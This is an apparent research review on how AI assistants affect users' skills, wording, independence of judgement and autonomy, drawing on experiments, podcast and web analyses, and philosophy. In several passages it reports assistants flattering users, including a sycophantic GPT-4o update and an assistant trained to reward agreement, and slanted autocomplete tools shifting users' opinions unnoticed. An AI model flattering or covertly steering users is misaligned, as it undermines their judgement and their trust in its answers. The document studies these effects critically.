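The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this filter by copying its answers, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in that group. The second experiment filtered people with a pretest they took before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

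A skipped problem also counts as unsolved. In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half the size of the gap in solving, so up to about half of the apparent loss of ability could come from people who didn't try. The rest more likely reflects missed practice, since the control group had worked through all the earlier problems themselves.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, which makes unaided work feel slower and harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. A less worrying possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the assistant. The control group in the later experiments also lost a sidebar, but it had contained only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips, which few people would miss. Skipping problems also didn't reduce participants' pay. Someone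 who skips a fraction problem in a paid survey might still persist with their own tax return.

Effort can also fall without any measured loss of knowledge. Fan describes an experiment in which 117 people worked on essays. Those with ChatGPT got better marks but monitored their own work less, and the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups learned.

Brain recordings have received much more attention than any of these results. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded people's electrical brain activity while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the study had 54 participants, and those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that the ChatGPT users remained less engaged when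 they later wrote without the tool, but only 18 people took part in that last session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

Weaker brain connectivity during a task may well mean that people are putting less effort into it, but it doesn't show that they have become worse writers. The evidence that people make less effort while they have an assistant is fairly good, but the evidence that this continues afterwards comes mostly from fractions and reading tasks that lasted a few minutes.

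### Who does the hard part

The usual explanation for these conflicting results is that people learn by doing the difficult part of a task, so an assistant's effect depends on whether they still do that part. Fan draws on the psychological idea of "desirable difficulties". Recalling something from memory and noticing and correcting mistakes make practice feel harder, but often make the learning last longer. People may learn less when an assistant removes those difficulties.

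Contractor and Reyes turn this into a simple model. A student divides effort between research and writing, and learns from both. An assistant that explains things increases what the student learns from each minute of reading. An assistant that writes the essay reduces learning, because the student's own work no longer improves the essay and the student has less reason to do it. The overall effect depends on which use dominates. Among the students who used AI in their experiment, 61% mainly worked with it, most often by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both.

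Graders rated the essays of students who had the AI do the work 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, writing alone, these students scored 0.14 standard deviations below the control group. Students who had worked with the AI scored 0.34 above the control group on the first test and were still 0.24 above it a week later. But the group that had the AI do the work probably contained only about seven people.

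Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant fix or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
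| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Having the assistant write code doesn't by itself seem to prevent learning. The two people with the best average did this, as did the four who handed over everything, but the two then asked about the code until they understood it. The slowest group also learned the least, so spending more time on the task doesn't guarantee learning.

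These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how that choice can distort comparisons. People who had the assistant but didn't use it later solved 89% of the problems alone, compared with 77% for the control group, who had no assistant. Neither group had any help, so the 12-point difference must come largely from the kind of person who ignores an assistant. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Some of that gap may also come from differences between the people, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

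Only random assignment can settle whether this explanation is right, and so far researchers have randomised the design of the assistant but not the thinking that people do with it. Fan calls it a strong candidate that nobody has established. More effort also isn't always better. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which feedback that told students what to change led to revisions far more often than prompts that only asked them to reflect. A beginner may not know what to do with a question such as "How could this be clearer?"

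People's reasons for doing the task may also matter. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the aim was to learn, warned them about the tests and paid them according to performance. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues offered no reward for correct answers. The same chatbot might help a student who wants to understand gene editing and hinder one who just wants to finish quickly. The subject may matter as well, because a good explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but people mostly learn to add fractions through practice.

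Deciding what to say is often one of the hard parts of writing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with a slanted autocomplete tool, replaying their sessions during the interviews, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging the tool's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then elaborated on what it had proposed. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. The student in case 2 likewise judged every suggestion but didn't come up with the arguments. Bhat and colleagues did not test whether people who write this way become worse at finding ideas alone.

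### Letting errors through

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied whether people notice when an assistant is wrong. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, gave the right answer to some puzzles and confidently defended the tempting wrong answer to others.

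In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Because it was wrong on randomly chosen puzzles, some people must have failed puzzles they would have solved alone. Those who consulted it followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), even though about half the answers it gave them were wrong.

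These people caught about 20% of the assistant's errors and overruled about 7% of its right answers. Suppose they did the same with an assistant that was right 90 times out of 100, and solved every puzzle on which they caught an error. They would get about 85 right, fewer than the 90 they would get by always deferring. With an assistant that was right 60 times, they would get about 64, slightly more than by always deferring.

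In the third experiment, some people earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither bonuses nor feedback. Because they received both, it's unclear which made the difference, and people rarely get either so quickly outside a laboratory.

This is strong evidence that people miss an assistant's errors while they are using it, but it doesn't show that using an assistant makes them worse at finding errors. To show that, a study would have to compare people who had used one for months with similar people who hadn't. The puzzles were also a hard test, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people were already inclined to give.

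Shen and Tamkin's quiz is the closest thing to evidence of a lasting effect on error detection. The gap between the two groups was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. If this result holds up, it matters more than a general drop in scores, because programmers need this skill to check an assistant's work. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and the quiz did not test participants on errors that an assistant had made while working for them.

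### How long the effects last

Most of these tests took place within minutes. The longest delay among the randomised experiments described here or by Fan was 45 days, in a study of 120 participants by Barcaui. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who had studied in the traditional way. This suggests some losses persist, but the gain Contractor and Reyes found also lasted at least a week.

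Longer-term data exist, but they don't come from randomized experiments. Fan describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised tests. A likely explanation is that many of them used ChatGPT during the unsupervised tests, though other things also changed over those years.

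Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who were still learning, whereas deskilling, in the sense of losing an ability, can only happen to people who were already competent. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors performing endoscopies, which suggests that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations can erode their ability to diagnose unaided. Liu and colleagues describe that evidence as largely correlational, and the doctors were using specialised medical software rather than a chatbot. Experienced people may even gain from an assistant. According to Contractor and Reyes, a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones.

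Surveys can't establish whether using AI weakens people's thinking. Shen and Tamkin mention some in which frequent AI users report weaker critical thinking, but people who already dislike hard thinking may use AI more. People are also poor judges of what they have learned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with and without AI rated their own knowledge almost identically, although their test scores differed.

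None of these studies measures lasting dependence, meaning an inability to stop using an assistant or to manage without it. One theory predicts that it will develop because repeated delegation weakens people's ability to work alone, which makes them delegate more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* attributes this theory to Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 students. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, take the assistant away for several weeks, and see whether their skill returned with practice. They would then have to give the assistant back and see whether people used it for things they could now do themselves. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the manager in case 4 would trust her own reading of a contract again after a month without the assistant.

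## Whether the spread of AI wording and ideas is ordinary cultural influence

Of the four cases, case 1 is the easiest to defend as ordinary cultural influence. The researcher says "nuanced" in meetings because she kept seeing the word while drafting with an assistant, and people have always picked up words from what they read and hear. She has also lost no skill that matters to her. But this defence assumes that an assistant is much like the sources people learned from before, and it differs from them in some respects.

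### How words and habits normally spread

Much of the spread comes from people imitating others without noticing. Speakers tend to drift towards the vocabulary of whoever they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. Prestige affects whom they copy, so trainee doctors start to sound like consultants. Teachers pass on habits deliberately, such as stating a conclusion before the evidence. People also conform because it is awkward to be the only person in an office who avoids a phrase. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites research suggesting that conformity can weaken critical judgement and let the majority's advice dominate.

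*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) builds on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's view of a language as a pool of competing variants, such as "explore", "look into" and "delve into". People build their own way of speaking from the part of the pool they encounter, and the language changes when enough people choose the same variants. Han argues that people still make this choice, but that assistants change how often people encounter each variant.

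People objected to older influences too. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a text cannot answer questions. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill complained that people who merely follow custom never exercise their judgement, and that the English increasingly read, heard and saw the same things. He wanted the state to ensure that every child was educated, but not to run most of the schools, because he feared this would mould people to be alike.

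Most people now think that writing and mass schooling did more good than harm, but Thamus and Mill may still have been right about the harms. Socrates' complaint that writing can't answer questions doesn't apply to an AI assistant, but the other complaints fit rather well.

### AI wording on the web, in journals and in speech

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English-language web pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The study cautions that this higher figure may not hold for the whole web, because only 10–15% of pages carry a date. The detector also flagged about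 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, so a small part of the 10% is probably human writing.

On pages published after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 between early 2023 and early 2024 and has hardly risen since. Em dash use began rising later and roughly doubled between early 2024 and early 2026.

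These counts cannot show whether people's own habits have changed, because the detector cannot distinguish a page generated with ChatGPT from one written by a person who has come to write like it. Estimates for scholarly writing have the same limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites one analysis implying that authors processed at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts with a language model, and another in which AI-modified content reached 22% in computer science papers.

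Unscripted speech is better evidence of habit than writing, because speakers can't paste in AI-generated text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier had rated as spontaneous (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024, since updated). For each word, they built a comparison series from words that ChatGPT doesn't particularly favour and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" averaged about 44% above its comparison series 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

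Use of "delve" then fell back, and by early 2026 it was about 15% below its comparison series. The fall began around when people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Later GPT models also used it less, and Han points out that the podcast data can't separate the effects of these two changes because they came so close together. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has remained elevated.

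Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, got a weaker result from 22 million words of podcast conversation. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Synonyms of these words, such as "explore", showed no overall change. Neither podcast study recorded who had used an assistant, so they don't show whether the words have reached people who never use one, though that seems likely.

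Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used a randomly assigned word from each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Participants then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Studies of people talking to each other have found effects of similar size.

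Three minutes is a short gap, however. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, some students were allowed to use AI for one essay-writing session and others were not. A detector classed 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated in the first group's essays. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

### Whether variety falls

A word can spread without making a language less varied. Han points out that variety falls only if people use the alternatives less. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, the words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not decline.

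Experiments conflict on whether writing with an AI assistant makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises one in which argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model, and another in which a model's ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI made students' essays no more similar, either at the time or a week later. They suggest this is because open-ended essay questions leave room for many answers, but that can't be the whole explanation if the argumentative essays were open-ended too. The students had also all received an introductory reading on their topic, so their essays may have had less variety to lose.

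The instructions people give a model also affect how uniform the resulting writing is. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions. AI improved the essays and made some aspects of their structure more uniform, but the number of perspectives in each essay varied more. With a more specific prompt, the same model made the depth of argument more varied instead of less.

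In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether the loss of variety pushes writing towards one culture's style. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some received short suggestions from GPT‑4o as they typed. With suggestions, the Indian and American texts were more alike (0.54 on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.48 without them). The suggestions moved Indian writers towards unaided American writing more than they moved Americans the other way.

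Part of the change was in what people mentioned. One Indian participant who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who had suggestions wrote about family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Style changed too. In emails, which gave participants little reason to mention food or festivals, a classifier trained to tell Indian from American authors was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Corrected grammar doesn't explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

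About half of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays came from the suggestions. The researchers didn't test how people wrote afterwards on their own, so the experiment shows that the texts changed but not whether the writers' habits did.

The same suggestions cut the Indian participants' writing time by 35% and made their vocabulary more varied. Nearly all of these participants already spoke English, so people who struggle with it might gain more. Someone applying for a job in a second language may gladly give up some individuality for these gains. Yakura and colleagues agree that models make formal English easier for non-native speakers, but they warn of a new stigma, since readers may take words known to be common in AI writing as a sign of low skill.

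### What makes cultural influence ordinary

If familiarity alone doesn't make an influence acceptable, something else must explain why people worry so little about books, teachers and friends. Five features seem to matter: people learn from many independent sources, they influence those sources in return, change is slow enough to notice and resist, anyone can criticise it, and nobody controls the whole. Few real cultures have all five. Mill feared that state-run schools would leave people with too few sources, under one controller.

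Within a conversation, users and assistants influence each other's wording. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely each side was to use a noun when the other had just used it, in real conversations with GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4. For users, the probability rose by 14 percentage points, close to the 10 to 13 points that Blevins found between people. For ChatGPT it rose by 44 points, though part of that must come from answering questions, which is hard to do without repeating their nouns. But ChatGPT's adaptation to one user doesn't affect what it says to others unless OpenAI trains on the conversation, whereas a friend who picks up a phrase may pass it on.

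AI's influence can spread unusually fast. Words typical of AI models became twice as common on newly published web pages in about a year, and the flattering GPT‑4o update reached ChatGPT's users in two days. People's speech changes more slowly, and "delve" took about a year and a half to peak in podcasts.

The fall of "delve" also suggests that criticism can work, since discussion of the word in the press and on social media gave speakers a reason to avoid it. But people have to notice a habit before they can object to it. A slightly blander description of Diwali is much harder to notice than "delve", and nearly everyone in the picture game failed to notice their own habit.

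No single company controls how all AI assistants write, but each developer has a lot of control over its own assistant. When editing text, OpenAI's later models use "delve" less than human writers do. A newspaper editor can also ban a word, but only from one newspaper. This control matters most when whoever holds it has an aim, as with the slanted autocomplete.

Assistants do worst on independence, because a user who switches to a competitor may not get a very different source. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

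Some of this agreement among models may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and might fool people too. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, which should account for factors such as question difficulty.

Research on creative writing has a similar problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors for time fall into just two groups. They collected 750 responses from 15 newer models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of other comparisons, and better prompts made models' responses more varied. The original study had not collected metaphors from people, who may compare time to a river almost as often.

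### Why shared sources matter

A shared favourite word does little harm, but shared errors can. Suppose that n people estimate some quantity, that each person's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is then n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average error:

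s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With s = 1 and a million people, the standard deviation of the average is 0.001 if r is 0 and about 0.45 if r is 0.2. The average of a million people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is therefore no more accurate than the average of five people whose errors are independent.

In real crowds, however, people's errors are already correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, so about 0.2 is normal without AI. The worry is that assistants could raise it. Spiro asked GPT‑4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The table shows how different correlations would affect a crowd of a million people.

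| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average error | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.3 |

Copies of one model show the same effect on a small scale. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

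A good assistant can also make each person more accurate, which the comparison so far leaves out. For a large group, the standard deviation of the average error is about s√r. Suppose that an assistant lowers s, the standard deviation of each person's error, from 1 to 0.7 but raises r, the correlation between people's errors, from 0.2 to 0.6. The standard deviation of the group's average error then rises from 0.45 to 0.54, even though each person is more accurate. If s falls to 0.5 instead, it drops to 0.39. Lost independence therefore does the most damage where a society relies on many people's errors cancelling out, as in elections and markets, and matters less to someone who needs the right dose of a medicine.

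Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people getting closer to the truth. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because the later forecasts dated from early 2023, only a few months after the release, and the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users also forecast much better than the models did, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

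### Print, radio and the short loop

A common reply is that print and radio had the same effects, and it has considerable merit. Printing promoted the standardisation of written language, as Anderson and colleagues note. Yakura and colleagues compare assistants, with their few providers and many users, to early broadcasting. Broadcasting did not make everyone speak alike. Britain kept its regional accents even though most BBC announcers spoke with much the same accent for decades.

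The blog post *What Happens When You SFT a Human on an LLM* (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on examples) argues that AI differs from earlier media because they did not keep changing in response to their users. The printing press of 1600 was much like that of 1500, whereas each new model is trained on text by people who have spent years talking to earlier models. Newspapers are a better comparison than the press, since they changed what they printed every day, partly in response to sales and readers' letters. A newer feature of AI seems to be that developers may train a model on what people write as if it were independent evidence of what people think, when some of it came from an earlier model.

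Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out what this double counting could do. In their model, users make their own imperfect observations of some quantity and pass their beliefs to one assistant, which combines them and reports back. Each user treats the report as separate evidence, although it already contains that user's own view, and so becomes too confident. The assistant then takes in the overconfident beliefs as new evidence, and the cycle repeats. Let N be the number of users plus the assistant, λ₁ the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the assistant's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Beliefs settle on the truth unless

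(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

in which case the group becomes ever more confident of something false. "False" covers any value except the exact truth, so the result doesn't say how large the error will be.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the lock-in threshold. An assistant with a billion users would cross it far more easily, but only if the weight it gives each user (λ₁) doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. If the assistant gave all its users together the weight of a single source, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require the weight users give the assistant (λ₂) to be above 1, which means they would have to trust it more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and other ways new evidence can enter.

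Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using about a year of data from 167,062 users. If the loop narrows people's ideas, their messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up when a new version of the model arrives. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell in messages to GPT‑4 but rose in messages to GPT‑3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. But when they followed the heaviest users individually, the effect on the study's main measure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the researchers call the evidence early-stage. What people ask a chatbot about can also change without any change in what they believe.

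Speakers and OpenAI's models both came to use "delve" less after its rise, so at least for words, training models on what people produce does not always entrench what people have started to say more often. Habits that nobody recognises as AI habits may last longer. They would also be harder for developers to detect because, as Yakura and colleagues argue, human language can no longer serve as an independent point of comparison.

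### The borrowed phrases

In case 1, the researcher picked up "nuanced" in an ordinary way. She imitated something she had read many times, and her two colleagues seem to have picked it up from her as they might have from anyone. She can drop it if someone teases her. "Underscore" is a less typical example because it became rarer in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied and never appeared in those that Anderson and colleagues used, so people may take it up in writing more than in speech.

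Imitating the wording one reads is ordinary, but an AI assistant is a less ordinary source because millions of other people read the same words it often uses. When a user picks up "nuanced", her writing becomes a little more like theirs. The harm would be greater if she picked up a way of judging evidence, such as treating a survey with a low response rate as good enough. Suppose her two colleagues use the same assistant and have the same habit. When all three agree that a survey is sound, she will feel she has three opinions. If their errors have the usual correlation of 0.2, those opinions are worth about two independent ones. If the assistant has raised the correlation to 0.77, they are worth about 1.2, and she would do better to ask someone who learned the job without it.

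## What it means for a user's beliefs and choices to be their own

A belief can be a person's own even if it came from a teacher, a newspaper or an assistant. But a guru or a secretly slanted writing tool seems to leave people with beliefs that are not their own. Theories of autonomy try to explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most of them combine competency conditions, which concern abilities such as reasoning and self-control, with authenticity conditions, which concern whether the desires and values a person acts on are really hers.

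Most adults have basic autonomy, the minimum that makes someone responsible for her own decisions. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody fully reaches. An assistant can move a user further from ideal autonomy while leaving her basic autonomy intact.

### A device that is always right

Critics often complain that AI assistants make mistakes. The short story "The Whispering Earring" is a good test for theories of autonomy because it describes an adviser that makes none, so only the critics' other complaints could apply.

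Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, describes an earring that whispers advice. Its first words are always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion, and its advice is always better than what she would have decided alone. It has no goal except her happiness. At first it advises her on major decisions, then on small ones such as what to eat for breakfast, and eventually it dictates single muscle movements, which she carries out by reflex. None of the 274 wearers on record regretted following its advice, and most ended up rich and loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away. A visitor tries the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it away.

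Readers disagree about whether the earring's wearers lose anything. One commented that if someone is living such a good life, it hardly matters who is living it. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and lived a better version of the same life. *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, an online discussion, quotes a follow-up by Alexander saying that the parable was about becoming too powerful oneself, not about technology, though readers have applied it to AI assistants.

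### Approving of one's own desires

People can have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. Harry Frankfurt's work on free will became a model for theories of autonomy. His test is whether a person wholeheartedly wants to act on the desire that moves her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on a strict version of this view, an addict who has no objection to the addiction is autonomous, while one who would rather resist is not.

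Philosophers often say that autonomous people "identify with" their desires, but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean admitting that a desire is part of oneself, which even a reluctant addict can do. If it means approving of the desire, almost everyone fails that test, because people have plenty of traits that they dislike and are still responsible for. Gerald Dworkin changed his similar view partly because of such objections. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to require only the capacity to ask oneself whether one identifies with a desire.

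On this view, an assistant should help people act on desires they stand by, and should leave them able to ask which desires those are. In case 3, the users who wrote "it wasn't me" after sending a scripted message were disowning it. But what people do against their better judgement usually still counts as their own action, so the recipient can reasonably hold them to the message. Users who are happy with their scripted messages pass the test. In case 4, the answer depends on how the manager feels about checking everything with the assistant. If she wishes she could trust her own reading but can't stop checking, she resembles the reluctant addict.

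The earring's wearers pass this test easily, since none of them regrets following its advice. *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, an essay defending the earring, compares it to ADHD stimulants. Its author takes these and approves of their effects even when off them, but the wearers never give their opinion of the earring while free of its influence.

### When the influence produces the approval

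The main objection to endorsement theories is that an influence that changes what people want can also change what they approve of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. The wife willingly wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. Frankfurt's theory seems to imply that she is autonomous. Many feminist philosophers disagree, because women in her society learn to want this. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, since the same upbringing may have produced that too, and the same problem arises at every further level of approval.

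A user who has spent a year asking an assistant which arguments are good may approve of the assistant by standards she got from it, so her approval is a poor guide to whether her beliefs are her own. Ratings are unreliable for the same reason, because users rate a flattering response while they are still enjoying the flattery.

In reply, John Christman looks at how people came to have their values. He holds, roughly, that a value is someone's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she acquired it, provided that nothing distorts her reflection. She is alienated from a value if she feels it as a burden that doesn't fit who she is. A value can be her own even if she didn't choose it and can't change it. Similarly, most people feel at home in their native language, though they didn't choose it and can't easily lose it.

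This theory handles case 4 well. The manager's confidence in her judgement comes partly from an assistant whose training rewarded agreement. If she learned that and stopped feeling reassured, her confidence would fail the test. The student with the slanted autocomplete might react the same way on learning that someone had set it to favour one side. A sender of scripted messages already knows where the words came from, so the theory adds less in that case.

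The earring warns its wearers but gives no reason. *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* presents the warning as closer to informed consent than to predation, while conceding that it falls far short of modern medical standards. The priests revealed what happens to wearers' brains only when questioned, so most wearers presumably never knew. Christman would judge this by how they would have felt about their lives if they had known, and some would surely have taken the earring off.

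People can't apply this test to a change they can't detect. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore proposes that a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. People often miss such influence. In Jakesch's early experiment with a slanted writing assistant, only 10% of participants noticed the slant when it matched their own opinion, and only 30% when it didn't. *Autonomy by Design* describes another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, in which people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI. When these people later worked without the AI, they still made more errors than people who had never had it.

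Learning about an influence may also come too late to undo it. In the later autocomplete experiments, telling people about the slant after they had written did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Perhaps they still accepted the opinion knowing how they had come to hold it, or perhaps they couldn't give it up. Only the first would meet Christman's condition for the opinion to be their own.

The requirement that nothing distort a person's reflection is the harder problem. A cult member might hear the full story of how the cult recruited him and feel only gratitude. Christman can answer that the cult has damaged his ability to question it, but that answer requires a way to tell influences that damage reflection from those that improve it, as a good education does. *Personal Autonomy* notes that it is very difficult to draw this distinction without relying on the idea of autonomy that the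 theory was supposed to explain.

A developer could partly address the problem by describing a method of influence to people who have never used the assistant and asking whether they would accept it. Their answers wouldn't prove that a particular user's approval is her own, but the assistant wouldn't have produced them.

### Responding to reasons

On other theories, whether a person governs herself depends on how well she responds to reasons. The demanding version requires her motives to respond to a wide enough range of the reasons that actually exist. A weaker version requires only that she can judge her motives by what she already believes and wants, and change them accordingly. *Personal Autonomy* uses Othello to question the demanding version. He is wrong about Desdemona and perhaps too jealous to weigh the evidence, but killing her is still his own act.

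Either way, an assistant should leave its users able to revise their beliefs and choices when the reasons for them change. In case 4, the assistant usually agrees with the manager whether or not she is right, so her confidence no longer depends on the facts. A colleague who always agreed with her would do similar damage. This fits the conclusion of *AI as IA* (2025) that autonomy considerations seem to be the same for human and AI advisers. In case 3, a user waits three to four hours to reply because the assistant suggested it. If it had suggested twenty minutes, he might have done that instead, without being able to explain why either delay suited the recipient.

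The earring is a hard case here. The wearer's behaviour responds very well to reasons, but only because the earring does, and she would also follow an identical-looking earring that gave false advice. In their work on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza add that the process that responds to reasons must be the person's own. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, this involves seeing oneself as an agent and accepting that one is a fair target for reactions such as blame. A new wearer could do that, but a wearer whose limbs move in response to hisses and clicks probably couldn't.

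The essay defending the earring replies that people already delegate a great deal, since nobody consciously works out which muscles to contract to say a word. But the earring also takes over the choice of what to say. As one commenter on the essay put it, if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. Delegating in this way is a loss only when doing the activity oneself is part of the point, as it is for chess and for many people's writing, but not for most people's tax returns.

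Someone who misunderstands what she is dealing with may also fail to respond to reasons. Marchegiani argues in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024) that not telling users they are talking to a chatbot diminishes their autonomy, and cites a 2023 study in which people could tell chatbots from humans only 60% of the time. One explanation is that people who are mistaken about what they are doing haven't fully agreed to do it. A woman who confides in a chatbot she believes is a sympathetic stranger has agreed to tell a person, not to send text to a company's software.

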